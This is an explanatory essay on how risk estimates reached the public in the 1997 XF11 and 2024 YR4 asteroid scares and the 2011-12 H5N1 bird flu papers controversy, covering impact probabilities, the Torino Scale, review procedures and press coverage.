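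Marsden's press sheet had also listed years in which old photographs might show the asteroid. Eleanor Helin and Ken Lawrence of JPL soon found it on films taken in March 1990 at Palomar Observatory in California. Astronomers now had eight years of data instead of three months, and both groups calculated a miss of about 600,000 miles, two and a half times the distance to the Moon. Marsden's correction came too late for the evening news.

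On Friday the *New York Post* ran "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!" and told NASA it needed "a 'Crash' Course in Math", although NASA's laboratory had done the calculation correctly. Other outlets reported that astronomers were still debating the asteroid's path. Marsden's associate Daniel Green protested that they had "never disagreed". In fact, the astronomers had disagreed about a collision for most of Thursday, but they had resolved the disagreement by Friday.

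### What went wrong

Overwhelming evidence supports Chapman's main charge, that the data in hand already excluded an impact in 2028. The Finnish astronomer Karri Muinonen later found that the observations made by 22 December showed the probability of impact was below 10⁻⁴². In June 1998, ten specialists, including Chapman, signed a joint statement, NASA's *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth* (1998). They explained that Marsden's centre had not calculated a probability, so the word "small" was "largely subjective".

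Marsden conceded most of this in a circular that April, then retracted part of the concession. In a talk printed as *1997 XF11* (Marsden, 1999), he said a collision in 2028 would have needed "highly unusual circumstances", such as an earlier encounter with another asteroid. He also admitted that it had been a little strong to call a pass inside the Moon's distance "virtually certain", since Muinonen put the chance at 72 percent.

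Marsden defended the announcement by saying that it had led to the 1990 images, which he called "science working at its best". It did lead to them, within a day, but they changed only the predicted distance of an asteroid that was already certain to miss. JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998), a press release issued that Thursday, stated that Yeomans and Chodas had ruled out an impact before anyone found the old films. Most reporters missed this, and Chapman complained a year later that many of the best science writers still believed the old photographs had ruled out the impact. People who believe that will want more searches of photographic archives, but the case called for someone to check the calculation. Marsden could also have searched for old films without involving newspapers, by telephoning the few observers likely to have them.

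In *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* (Chapman, 1998), Chapman also blamed Marsden's habit of holding back data, which prevented anyone else from making independent calculations on the full set. The missing data only partly explains the scare, because the measurements Marsden had posted were enough to exclude an impact, and for more than two months nobody used them. JPL had the software but no funding to do the work, and NASA officials wrongly assumed that Marsden was an expert at such calculations.

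Marsden's claims about later years were better supported. A close pass in 2028 would have changed the asteroid's orbital period from 1.73 years to anything between about 1.53 and 1.99 years. With a period of 9/5 years, it would complete five orbits in nine years and meet the Earth again in October 2037. A period of 12/7 years would bring it back in 2040. To acquire one of these periods, it would have had to pass through a tiny region of space near the Earth, which astronomers call a keyhole.

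Marsden estimated the chance of a hit in one of those years by dividing the Earth's diameter by the length of the Earth's orbit, which gives 1.4 in 100,000, and then dividing by the asteroid's period in years. The result is a little under 1 in 100,000. Chodas agreed that the risk had been about that size until the 1990 images eliminated it, so impacts after 2028 had been possible on the earlier data. But Marsden worked this out in the months after the scare, so it cannot have been his reason for the warning. The risk was also small by ordinary standards. Astronomers at the time put the chance that an undiscovered asteroid at least a kilometre wide would hit the Earth at about 1 in 100,000 every year, or roughly 1 in 2,000 over 50 years.

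Yeomans also drew criticism. He and Chodas had misread their own results for a time because a plotting program drew the strip at right angles to its true direction, though the mistake did not affect their conclusion. Chodas's computer had returned a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but Chapman thought it irresponsible to insist on odds longer than about one in a billion, for the reason that Ord and colleagues later gave about colliders. Muinonen's first upper limits were much higher, between 4 and 20 in a million, which explains why Columbia University's *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* (1998) could report that every team but JPL's thought the chance small but not zero. The best wording came from Carl Pilcher, a NASA official, who said the asteroid was "not going to hit".

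Chapman considered the headlines fully warranted, given who had issued the warning, and mainly blamed the scientists. That seems fair for the first few hours. After that, a reporter could have asked Marsden what the probability was and who had calculated it, and would have learned that nobody at his centre had. *Newsweek* had covered Marsden's quarrel with Yeomans over the comet in 1992, so Yeomans was an obvious second person to call, and he had the answer by Wednesday evening.

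### From private review to open posting

Less than a week after the scare, NASA asked the astronomers to confer before raising another alarm. It also wanted about 24 hours' notice of any announcement. Benny Peiser, who ran an internet forum on asteroid risks, preferred false alarms to secrecy: "the more it happens in the public, the better." Under pressure, Marsden started releasing more data sooner, and other groups began routinely calculating future close approaches.

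In 1999 Milani tried to show how to release an impact prediction properly. He had found a chance of about one in a billion that another mile-wide asteroid, 1999 AN10, would hit the Earth decades later. He sent his paper to several colleagues, gave them two weeks to object and then posted it on his website. Because he hadn't announced it, the paper looked like a secret when Peiser found it there. Peiser alleged a cover-up, and newspapers around the world carried the story, although the risk was far too small to deserve the coverage.

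The International Astronomical Union (IAU) turned private checking into a formal procedure. Its *Position Statement* (2001) sets out one version, which worked as follows.

- The procedure was meant for any predicted impact at least as likely as a hit by an unknown object of similar size in the same period.
- Before publishing anything, the scientists who made the prediction sent their data and calculations in confidence to IAU officials and a team of five specialists, which included Chodas, Yeomans, Milani and Muinonen.
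- The reviewers normally replied within 72 hours.
- If they agreed that the risk was significant, the IAU posted a statement once the scientists had gone public. If they disagreed with the analysis or with each other, their comments went privately to the scientists.

The review was voluntary, and the scientists could publish whenever they chose, so unlike a journal's embargo, it did not control when news came out.

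The review was first used in November 2000, when the team confirmed that a small object, 2000 SG344, had a low probability of hitting the Earth in 2030 (Spaceflight Now, *Space object found that could hit Earth in 2030*, 2000). New data soon ruled out an impact that year. CBS News called it the second embarrassing asteroid announcement in recent years, after Marsden's. But unlike Marsden's, this warning was correct given the data available. Review can catch calculation errors, but even a correct estimate may change when new observations arrive.

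By 2002 JPL was posting impact calculations on its public web pages. That summer a reporter found one for the asteroid 2002 NT7 and spread word that it was on course to hit Earth in 2019. Within days, further observations ruled out that impact. *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005) reports that the IAU's working group still decided astronomers should share what they know when they know it, but only after spending at least a few days checking the calculations and collecting a little more data. Astronomers still checked first in 2025, when several centres compared their results for 2024 YR4.

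A 72-hour review can work when a possible impact is decades away, but it is too slow when one seems imminent. In January 2004, an observatory in New Mexico recorded four images of an object that, on a first calculation, seemed about to hit Earth. Astronomers ruled out an impact in less than half a day, but they relied on unofficial and often unfunded contacts, according to an account published by SpaceRef.

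### The Torino Scale

Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted something like the Richter scale for asteroids, so that the public could tell a routine discovery from a dangerous one. He consulted science journalists as well as astronomers, and a workshop in Turin adopted his scale in June 1999. Astronomers give an asteroid a whole number from 0 to 10, based on the probability of an impact and the energy it would release. They estimate the energy from the asteroid's size, density and speed.

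| Level | Meaning since the 2005 revision |
|---|---|
| 0 | Practically no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do damage |
| 1 | A routine discovery; a collision is extremely unlikely |
| 2 to 4 | Deserves attention from astronomers |
| 5 to 7 | Astronomers urgently need to find out whether it will hit; at 7, governments should plan together |
| 8 to 10 | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

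In December 2004 astronomers gave 2004 MN4, the asteroid now called Apophis, about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. It was roughly 1,000 feet wide, big enough to devastate a region. Its size and chance of impact together put it at level 4 on the Torino scale, the highest anyone had assigned. Further tracking ruled out the 2029 impact. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) reported that the much smaller 2024 YR4 reached only level 3 when its chance of impact was about 1.5 percent.

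CNEOS, NASA's centre for tracking such objects, points out that the scale does not account for how soon an impact might come. A score can also be wrong if the estimate behind it is wrong. Binzel had scored 1997 XF11 at 3.5 instead of zero on an earlier five-point version because he used the mistaken 1-in-1,000 estimate.

The original wording of the Torino scale caused more trouble than its numbers. The scale described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern" and level 1 as "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers meant that somebody should keep observing the object, but Binzel found that the public took it to mean that scientists were worried and were watching to see whether everyone would die. The revision announced in April 2005 kept the calculations but changed "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers" and called level 1 a "routine discovery". It also added that new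 observations would very probably reduce the level to 0.

This change was sensible because readers could learn in advance what would probably happen next. But some of the new wording is advice about what the public should care about, which no one can calculate from an orbit. Binzel acknowledged that people would set their own thresholds. He has also suggested, in Science News Explores' *Killers from Outer Space*, that an asteroid below level 5 should not really make the newspapers. By that standard, the press should have ignored a 2 percent chance of regional devastation, which is hard to expect when reporters can read the figure on a public website.

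Marsden disliked the scale because it did not show how uncertain an orbit was. Adler (2005) reports in *Impact risk scale revised* that he proposed dividing the time astronomers had tracked an object by the time left until the first possible impact. If the result was below 0.01, the event was "of no conceivable interest". By 11 March 1998, astronomers had tracked 1997 XF11 for 88 days, and the supposed danger was more than 30 years away. The ratio was about 0.008, so by his own test Marsden should not have publicized the possible impact.

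In September 2014 a workshop advising the new International Asteroid Warning Network went further and recommended dropping probability from the scale. Leonard David, a space journalist who took part alongside asteroid scientists, emergency managers and communication specialists, described the plan in *Asteroid Impact Threat*. The group suggested a "nonprobabilistic" scale called the Broomfield Hazard Scale, which would rate an impact by its effects. One participant argued that people tend to see danger as all or nothing, and that those in the affected area need to know whether to expect a flash of light, a sonic boom or a destructive shock wave.

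A rating of the damage alone would be useful once astronomers knew that an asteroid was going to hit. For an asteroid with a 2 percent chance of hitting, it would give headline writers a frightening description of the damage but not the low chance of impact. When David wrote, the network's steering committee had not yet reviewed the proposal. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) still rated asteroids on the two existing scales, the Torino Scale and the more technical Palermo Scale, which is meant for specialists. A checklist for the network's warning messages, hosted by ESA, includes a milder version of the idea. It lists a "colloquial/non-statistical qualifier of impact risk" along with the asteroid's size, predicted path and date of closest approach.

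## Asteroid 2024 YR4 and a probability that rose in public

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. It was growing fainter as it moved away. Soon afterwards, groups of orbit specialists at NASA's JPL, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Italian service NEODyS calculated a chance of about 0.05 percent that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

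The asteroid was about 60 metres wide. An asteroid a third as wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people. 2024 YR4 could have devastated a city but would not have threatened civilisation.

Further observations soon lower the chance of an impact for most newly discovered asteroids, but for 2024 YR4 the chance rose for more than seven weeks. The table gives JPL's figures, which Borzych collected in his review for NASA.

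| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 27 January | Just over 1% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| About 6 February | 1.9% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 20 February | Below 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) recall in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that the alarm over Apophis in 2004 lasted only a few days, because astronomers soon found the asteroid in older images. The estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth stayed above 1 percent for more than three weeks, and reporters had a new figure to explain every few days.

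### Why the chance rose before it fell

As with 1997 XF11, the asteroid's possible positions on the day formed a long, thin strip in space, but this time the strip ran across the Earth instead of missing it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along the strip. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers about 0.05 percent of a strip 25 million kilometres long. New measurements shorten the strip. If it shrinks to 1.27 million kilometres and still crosses the Earth, the Earth covers 1 percent of it. At 410,000 kilometres, the Earth covers 3.1 percent. Then one more set of measurements shortens the strip so much that it no longer reaches the Earth, and the chance of an impact drops almost to zero.

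If the asteroid were going to hit, the Earth would stay inside the strip and the chance of impact would climb towards 100 percent. Early on, a hit and a near miss look the same. Astronomers' knowledge of the asteroid's path improved during those weeks, but the path itself did not change.

Around 12 January, JPL's Davide Farnocchia simulated how future measurements might change the asteroid's impact probability. He told NASA's planetary defence office that there was a 70 percent chance it would pass 1 percent. He expected this in late February or early March, but the probability passed 1 percent on 27 January. His colleague Paul Chodas thought it might reach 4 or 5 percent "before (hopefully) dropping to zero".

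Specialists can expect a probability to rise without raising it at once, because they also have to allow for the chance that it will fall. An asteroid with a 1 percent chance of hitting might have a one-in-three chance of reaching 3 percent and a two-in-three chance of dropping to zero. The average of those outcomes is still 1 percent. By the same rule, a 70 percent chance of reaching 1 percent requires a current figure of at least 0.7 percent. JPL's figure was still only 0.55 percent on 21 January, so Farnocchia's forecast was probably somewhat too high, although it came true.

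On 4 February, Farnocchia gave an updated forecast to the International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates observers around the world. In the worst case in his presentation, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, the chance of impact rose above 20 percent. He thought the chance would probably drop below 0.1 percent, but it might still be significant when the asteroid faded from view in the spring.

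According to Borzych, news outlets often asked why the impact probability kept changing. A reporter could have prepared readers in January with one sentence saying that it might well rise before it fell to zero.

### Three calculations and a fixed threshold

Each of the three groups used its own methods, which gave NASA a check on its results and a backup. The backup mattered on 8 January, when wildfires in California closed JPL and shut down its servers. Farnocchia kept working from his home in Idaho.

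In the days after 21 January, JPL put the chance of impact at 0.5 percent, ESA at 0.99 percent and NEODyS at 0.89 percent. The groups met on 22 and 23 January to work out why their estimates differed, comparing how much weight each gave to doubtful measurements. According to Farnocchia's slides, they decided that small differences were acceptable but that 1 percent "should be crossed at the same time". All three estimates crossed it on 27 January.

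This avoided a few days in which NASA and ESA would have publicly disagreed about whether the asteroid had reached the official warning level. It also makes the three groups' agreement on that date weaker evidence than three separate results would have been. But the groups kept their own methods, and by 18 February their estimates differed again, with JPL at 3.1 percent, ESA at 2.8 and NEODyS at 2.3. The best-known figure for the peak is the highest of the three, and "between 2 and 3 percent" would have been a fairer summary of what astronomers knew.

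The peak also depended on very little new data. Micheli and colleagues report that moonlight prevented any new observations from 9 to 15 February. JPL then raised its figure to 3.1 percent using one new measurement from each of two telescopes. That evening, Farnocchia told NASA that further measurements would bring the figure down to 2.5 percent.

The warning network has to notify the United Nations when an object more than 10 metres wide has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. It did so on 29 January, for the first time outside an exercise. Governments and astronomers had agreed on this threshold years earlier, so nobody had to decide on the day whether the asteroid deserved a warning. In 1998 Brian Marsden had made that decision about another asteroid alone, without calculating a probability.

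The rule also required a second notice once the chance fell below 1 percent. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the chance as 1 in 26,000 and included pictures of the strip from 27 January, 18 February and 23 February. They show the strip shrinking around the Earth and then away from it.

A fixed threshold may become less useful as telescopes improve. Farnocchia noted that objects the size of 2024 YR4 hit the Earth about once in 5,000 years. If one in a hundred objects that reach a 1 percent chance of impact hits, an object of that size should reach 1 percent about every 50 years. But 10-metre objects hit about once a decade, so by the same arithmetic they could trigger ten warnings a year if astronomers found them all in time.

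Some of those warnings might stay unresolved for years. De Wit and colleagues calculated that a 10-metre asteroid on the same orbit as 2024 YR4 would have been too faint for any ground-based telescope by early February, while its chance of impact was still above 1 percent. Without the James Webb Space Telescope, astronomers could not have ruled out an impact that season.

### What the agencies told the public

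NASA made few public statements at first. Its officials expected the chance of an impact to fall and did not want to overdramatise it. JPL was already posting the figure on a public website, but NASA staff needed approval from their superiors to publish a summary. NASA published a blog post on 29 January, the day of the network's warning.

ESA released more information than NASA, and somewhat earlier, and a few news outlets wrongly concluded that NASA was not involved. Borzych thought coordinating the message had delayed information by a few days at most. JPL's specialists have since suggested that NASA approve a standard set of facts in advance, such as the current odds and the discovery date. That would be sensible, because a reporter who cannot get a plain summary from the agency will write one from its raw data or ask someone else.

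Richard Moissl, the head of ESA's planetary defence office, told colleagues that reporters were asking the agency a great many questions. He advised European partners to answer with the known facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1 percent chance of impact also means a 99 percent chance of no impact. The two figures are equivalent, but a headline that gives only the first leaves readers to work out the second. This advice makes sense even without the experiments that have tested how people understand such percentages. It would have been better if it had also included a warning that the chance of no impact might soon fall to 97 percent.

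NASA also decided not to publish a map of the places at risk. Its notices named the regions in general terms, but officials thought a detailed map would be irresponsible when the chance of impact was about 1 percent. A map of the Earth shows only where the asteroid could hit and leaves out the space where it would pass safely. Lindley Johnson, NASA's former planetary defence officer, asked other organisations not to put such maps online and to keep their messages in line with NASA's.

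His reasoning was sound, but the measurements were public and anyone with the right skills could calculate the path. An amateur calculated it fairly accurately, and a newspaper then redrew it over countries that had never been on it. An official picture might not have prevented this, but it would have given other editors something to check the wrong map against. The best picture would have been like those in the network's final notice, showing the whole strip with the Earth as a small dot on it.

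### Judging the coverage

Borzych called the episode "generally a public relations success". He examined 70 major articles and found that they gave substantial credit to NASA, ESA and JPL. He also concluded that most reporting, even in minor outlets, was not sensationalist and gave readers the facts about a small but real chance of impact. His main example of an exception was the redrawn map.

The 70 articles are good evidence that the agencies got credit for their work. They are weaker evidence about sensationalism, because Borzych did not say how many of them were sensational or what he would count as sensational. A proper content analysis would sort the articles by fixed rules, for example by whether the odds appeared in the headline or next to the description of the damage.

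NASA was also judging coverage of itself. Borzych, a US Air Force colonel, was on a fellowship in the agency's planetary defence office. The two officials who ordered his review, Kelly Fast and Lindley Johnson, had led the response. He interviewed 36 astronomers, engineers and officials, but no journalists.

People outside the agency were harsher. In *Asteroid 2024 YR4*, on the British Astronomical Association's forum, James complained that "the madness has already begun". By his account, David Rankin, an astronomer in Arizona, made reasonable remarks about a possible impact on the Moon, *New Scientist* "mildly sensationalised" them, and the popular press went much further. James blamed writers who did not understand orbits or probability, and sub-editors who wrote headlines to attract clicks.

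Western Plains App, a small Australian outlet, wrote that coverage had "leaned heavily on sensationalism" and that headlines had focused on plans to blow up the asteroid with nuclear weapons. Boslough (2026), in *Preventing And Correcting Spread Of Misinformation About Near‐Earth Objects*, argues more broadly that public interest in asteroids attracts coverage prone to spreading misinformation. The causes he lists include poorly trained journalists and online media that depend on clicks for revenue.

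None of these critics counted articles either. James's account is the most useful because he describes how an accurate remark became a frightening headline, but it is one example, and he chose it because it annoyed him. Borzych may well be right that most stories were accurate, but a reader who saw only headlines could still have formed the same impression as James.

The Associated Press covered the 25 February all-clear carefully. Dunn's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Is No Longer A Threat To Earth, Scientists Say* gave the new odds as 0.001 percent according to ESA and 0.0017 percent according to NASA. It also gave the earlier peak of about 3 percent, so readers could see how far the chance had fallen.

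### The first asteroid at level 3

Devogèle, Hainaut and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid-response characterization of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, call it the only asteroid to have reached level 3 on the Torino Scale. The much larger Apophis had gone straight to level 4. Most of their paper is about the asteroid's physical properties, such as how fast it rotates (once every 19.5 minutes). These details would have been crucial for planning a mission to deflect it.

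Universe Today's article on the paper, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Was Earth's First Real-Life Defense Test*, argues that the rating worked because "it got attention", above all from astronomers who could get time on the largest telescopes. Their measurements lowered the estimated probability of an impact, so on this view publicity helped to end the scare.

The lower rating had been less effective. The asteroid reached level 1 around 29 December, as it was moving out of range of NASA's remaining planetary radar, in California. A larger radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico could have tracked it for longer, but that telescope collapsed in 2020. The radar specialist Lance Benner told Borzych that Arecibo would probably have removed the asteroid from the risk list early on. NASA has since tested an automatic alert for level 1, so that specialists can act before the chance of impact rises.

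The press was right to cover the asteroid when it was at level 3. The official description of that level calls for public attention when the possible impact is less than ten years away, and this one was less than eight years away. By Binzel's standard, a level 3 asteroid should not have made the newspapers. But he also argued for openness, telling Wilkins (2025) in the interview *We don't want to keep an asteroid secret* that if astronomers hid an asteroid, "no one ever trusts you".

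Not everyone has adopted the 2005 rewording, which removed the word "concern". Twenty years later, Universe Today labelled level 3 "Concerning" in its list of the levels.

### The Moon, and stories that outlived the danger

The strip of possible positions shrank away from the Earth but still covered the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact rose to 3.8 percent in the spring of 2025 and 4.3 percent that June, higher than it had ever been for the Earth. A lunar impact would not have endangered people on the ground, but the debris could have damaged satellites.

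The figures from de Wit and colleagues show the same effect as the simple example. In 2025 the middle of the strip lay about 269,000 kilometres from the Earth, with an uncertainty of 23,000 kilometres either way. The positions where the asteroid would hit the Moon took up a stretch 2,630 kilometres long, starting 8,500 kilometres from the middle. If the possible positions follow a bell curve, about 4 percent of them fall within that stretch.

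The Webb telescope observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026 and reduced the uncertainty to 720 kilometres. The middle of the strip had moved away from the Moon, and the nearest position that would hit it was now 28 times the uncertainty away, so the chance of a lunar impact is effectively zero. NASA announced the result on 5 March, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* gives a miss distance of more than 20,000 kilometres. The new orbit also rules out an impact on Earth for the next 100 years.

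Some news outlets still published outdated odds. On 1 July 2026 the Russian site Vesti published Kazakov's *Earth May Collide with a Large Asteroid in 2032* (2026, title translated). The article gave the old chance of 0.0017 percent and quoted a scientist who explained that the asteroid would miss. In August, GameStar's German article *Kollision abgesagt* ("collision called off", 2026) correctly said at the top that the asteroid would not hit the Moon, but further down it still gave the chance as 4.3 percent.

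In late September, *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon* (2026), published by the Bangladeshi site bdnews24 and citing CNN, said the Webb telescope had approval to try again to observe the asteroid. Webb had already done this seven months earlier. In November, K-News in Kyrgyzstan repeated the claim in *The Asteroid That Will Spare Earth May Collide with the Moon Instead* (2026, title translated), also citing CNN. The 4.3 percent figure had once been correct, and an editor could have found the newer result by checking its date.

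## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The bird flu dispute went on for eight months before the public could read either of the papers. Astronomers, by contrast, posted their measurements of the asteroid 2024 YR4, so anyone with the right software could check the odds of an impact.

H5N1 is a flu virus that has devastated poultry flocks across Asia but rarely infects people. By early 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 583 confirmed human cases since 2003, of which 344 (59 percent) were fatal. The virus hardly ever passes between people, and two teams of virologists wanted to know whether that could change. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, led the other. Both teams altered the virus in the laboratory until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which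 flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities are known as gain-of-function research.

### From Malta to the front page

Fouchier described his results at a flu conference in Malta on 12 September 2011. No recording or transcript exists, but three journalists covered the talk. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, compared their accounts in *Science versus Spin* (2012). The conference newspaper quoted Fouchier as saying that the virus was "as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus" and that this was "very bad news, indeed". *Scientific American* also reported that it spread as easily as seasonal flu. Debora MacKenzie of *New Scientist* added that the virus had reached ferrets in separate cages "and killed them". Nobody publicly disputed any of this at the time.

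The story stayed small until 17 November, when NPR reported that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity was reviewing the work. The board advises the US government on research that someone could misuse. Reporters who followed up learned little. According to CIDRAP News' *H5N1 transmission experiment stirs concern* (2011), Fouchier would not comment before publication, and government flu experts declined to discuss the study or did not reply. The board's acting chair, Paul Keim, could confirm only that a review was under way. Outside critics were free to talk, and one, Thomas Inglesby, told NPR it was "just a bad idea" to make a lethal virus highly contagious.

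Five days later Fouchier told Martin Enserink of *Science*, the journal considering his paper, that his creation was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Enserink wrote that it could "change world history if it were ever set free". On 29 November *Popular Science* published *Should a New Recipe for Engineered Bird Flu*, whose full headline included "Potent Enough to Kill Millions". *UW a focus in avian flu controversy*, in the University of Wisconsin's student newspaper, the Daily Cardinal, mentioned other headlines about a "mutant killer virus" and "science gone wrong".

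Kawaoka was not answering interview requests, so reporters tended to assume that his virus was like Fouchier's. Scientific American's *Contagion* said that both men had made H5N1 spread "readily between humans" without making it less deadly. Neither man had shown this, since nobody had tested either virus in people and Kawaoka's had not killed any ferrets.

Some of the confusion came from Fouchier's own institution. In late November Erasmus posted a Q&A that began with the discovery that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought". The Dutch version was weaker, meaning roughly that the virus *could start* to spread more easily. In January Sandman's colleague Jody Lanard wrote to the press office and Fouchier to suggest a correction. She got no answer, and the sentence was still there in May. Physics Today's *New York Times, Washington Post examine science's bird flu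 dilemma* (2012) made the same mistake, describing the strain as "easily transmissible among humans".

### The request to remove details

On 20 December the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, announced the board's advice. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) asked the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The request was not binding. *Science* and *Nature*, which was considering Kawaoka's paper, indicated they might agree if the government found a way to get the details to scientists who needed them. A member of Fouchier's team said the team had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper.

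The board had never made such a request before, and *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* put the story on their front pages. Keim described the danger more cautiously than many of the headlines did. In CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), he said it was "not clear" that the experiments had created something that would destroy the world. He thought the results were heading in a very dangerous direction, but that nobody knew exactly how dangerous they were.

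*An Engineered Doomsday*, the lead editorial in *The New York Times* on 8 January, left that uncertainty out of its opening and stated as fact that the altered virus "could kill tens or hundreds of millions" if terrorists stole it or it got out of the laboratory. Later that month, in *Scientist Plays Down Danger of Flu Strain* (McNeil, 2012), the newspaper's reporter Donald McNeil wrote that "some scientists" believed Fouchier had created "potentially the most lethal virus in history", one that would kill more than half of those who caught it. The attribution was an improvement, but readers could not tell whether those scientists had read Fouchier's paper.

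On 20 January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause this kind of work for 60 days. Five days later Kawaoka broke his silence in *Nature*, saying that his virus was no more harmful to ferrets than the 2009 pandemic flu and that existing vaccines and drugs worked against it (CIDRAP News, *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal*, 2012).

The board explained its reasons on 31 January, in an article reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013). Its members unanimously agreed that the possible harm from publishing the papers in full outweighed the benefits. They gave no probability that anyone would misuse them, and wrote that such a judgment depends on the intentions and abilities of people who want to do harm.

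### The New York debate

Two days later, on 2 February, the New York Academy of Sciences held a public debate between the two sides. CIDRAP News' *Live debate airs major divisions in H5N1 research battle* (2012) gives the fullest account.

Michael Osterholm and Arturo Casadevall, board members speaking for themselves, argued for withholding the details. Osterholm accepted that a disaster might be unlikely but thought nobody could contain a pandemic flu once it escaped. A smallpox escape would worry him less, because a vaccine exists. He also saw little benefit in publishing, since the findings would not help health workers spot a dangerous strain in time. Casadevall at first favoured full publication but changed his mind during the board's discussions. He expected the details to come out eventually but thought a delay was still worthwhile.

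The virologists Peter Palese and Vincent Racaniello argued for publishing everything. Palese thought the danger was small because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people, and because laboratories already work safely with smallpox. Racaniello argued that nobody can predict which findings will prove useful. In the 1950s, for example, biologists discovered that bacteria cut up the genes of invading viruses, a finding that drew little notice but later led to the biotechnology industry. Racaniello's argument alone would justify publishing anything, however dangerous, so the case for publication depended heavily on whether Palese was right about the risk.

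Kawaoka had also argued in *Nature* that enough information was already public for a malicious expert to make such a virus, and that leaving out the details would mainly hinder scientists who were watching for similar changes in wild viruses. Declan Butler, a reporter for *Nature*, asked more than a dozen flu experts about the second claim. They valued the research but doubted that it would bring significant benefits soon. In 2011 the main public database received partial genetic sequences from only 160 H5N1 samples from around the world, and laboratories often sequenced samples months or years after collecting them. Butler's article comes closest to weight-of-evidence reporting in the dispute, because he asked specialists about one narrow question and reported where most of them stood.

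Palese and Osterholm also disagreed about the 59 percent death rate. Palese objected that it included only patients ill enough to reach a hospital. If doctors had missed nine mild infections for every confirmed case, the true rate would be 5.9 percent. He cited surveys in which blood tests showed past infection in 0.2 to 5.6 percent of people. Osterholm counted only the surveys that met WHO criteria and found 26 positive results among 5,533 people, or about 0.5 percent.

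Osterholm took his lower figure as evidence that doctors had missed few cases, but the number of missed cases depends on how many people had been exposed to the virus. If a million people had been exposed as much as those in the surveys, a 0.5 percent infection rate would mean about 5,000 infections, more than eight times the confirmed total. His claim that the exact rate hardly mattered was better supported. One-twentieth of 59 percent is about 3 percent, still above the roughly 2 percent death rate of the 1918 flu, which killed an estimated 50 million people.

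The bigger problem for reporters was that the 59 percent death rate came from people who had caught the wild virus, mostly from birds. Nobody knew what share of infected people an altered virus would kill, or whether it could spread among people at all. A story that combined the wild virus's death rate with the altered virus's spread in ferrets described a disease no one had observed.

Racaniello questioned whether ferrets could predict the effects on humans. Laurie Garrett, a former health reporter on the panel, replied that if they couldn't, she did not understand why anyone had done the experiment. Sandman noticed that experts who wanted to publish tended to say that ferrets were a poor guide to humans, that doctors had missed many mild cases and that a 1977 flu outbreak had not come from a laboratory. Their opponents took the other side on all three questions, although the questions are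 unrelated. He found hardly anyone with a mixture of views. A reporter who phoned one expert from each camp would therefore hear two incompatible accounts of the facts.

It was also hard to tell which view was more common. Osterholm said to Palese that Palese did "not represent the mainstream of influenzologists" on this issue. Racaniello said afterwards that all the virologists he knew disagreed with Osterholm, according to Scientific American's *Schism over H5N1 Avian Flu Research Leaks Out*. Neither cited a poll. The science writer Carl Zimmer admitted in *Flu Fighters* (2012) that he had tried to follow the reasoning for withholding the details but could not recount it "in a way that makes sense". This admission was more useful to readers than a tidy paraphrase of reasoning he did not understand.

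### What had happened to the ferrets

During the debate, most people following the story believed that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air. ABC News had visited his laboratory and reported in January that "all 40 ferrets died".

On 29 February, at a public meeting in Washington, Fouchier said this was wrong. Jon Cohen described the meeting for *Science* in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (2012). None of the ferrets infected through the air had died or become severely ill. Of eight infected through the nose, one became severely ill and none died. The virus was deadly only when the researchers put very high doses into the animals' lungs.

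| Early report | What Fouchier later presented |
|---|---|
| Spreads as efficiently as seasonal flu (Fouchier in Malta) | It reached three of four ferrets in a neighbouring cage, then two of two in a second test; it grew more slowly than seasonal flu and reached much lower levels |
| Kills ferrets that catch it through the air (*New Scientist*, ABC News) | None of them died |
| Spreads readily between humans (Scientific American) | Nobody had tested this |
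| Could kill tens or hundreds of millions (*An Engineered Doomsday*) | Experiments on ferrets could not establish this or rule it out |

The new figures were reassuring, but they came from very few animals. Fouchier said that seven ferrets had caught the virus through the air. If the virus killed one in five, all seven would still survive about 21 percent of the time (0.8 to the power of 7). Their survival makes a death rate near 60 percent in ferrets very unlikely, but it does not show that the virus was mild. Fouchier also suggested that earlier bouts of seasonal flu would protect most people from severe disease. Osterholm replied that the only data supporting this came from an experiment on ferrets.

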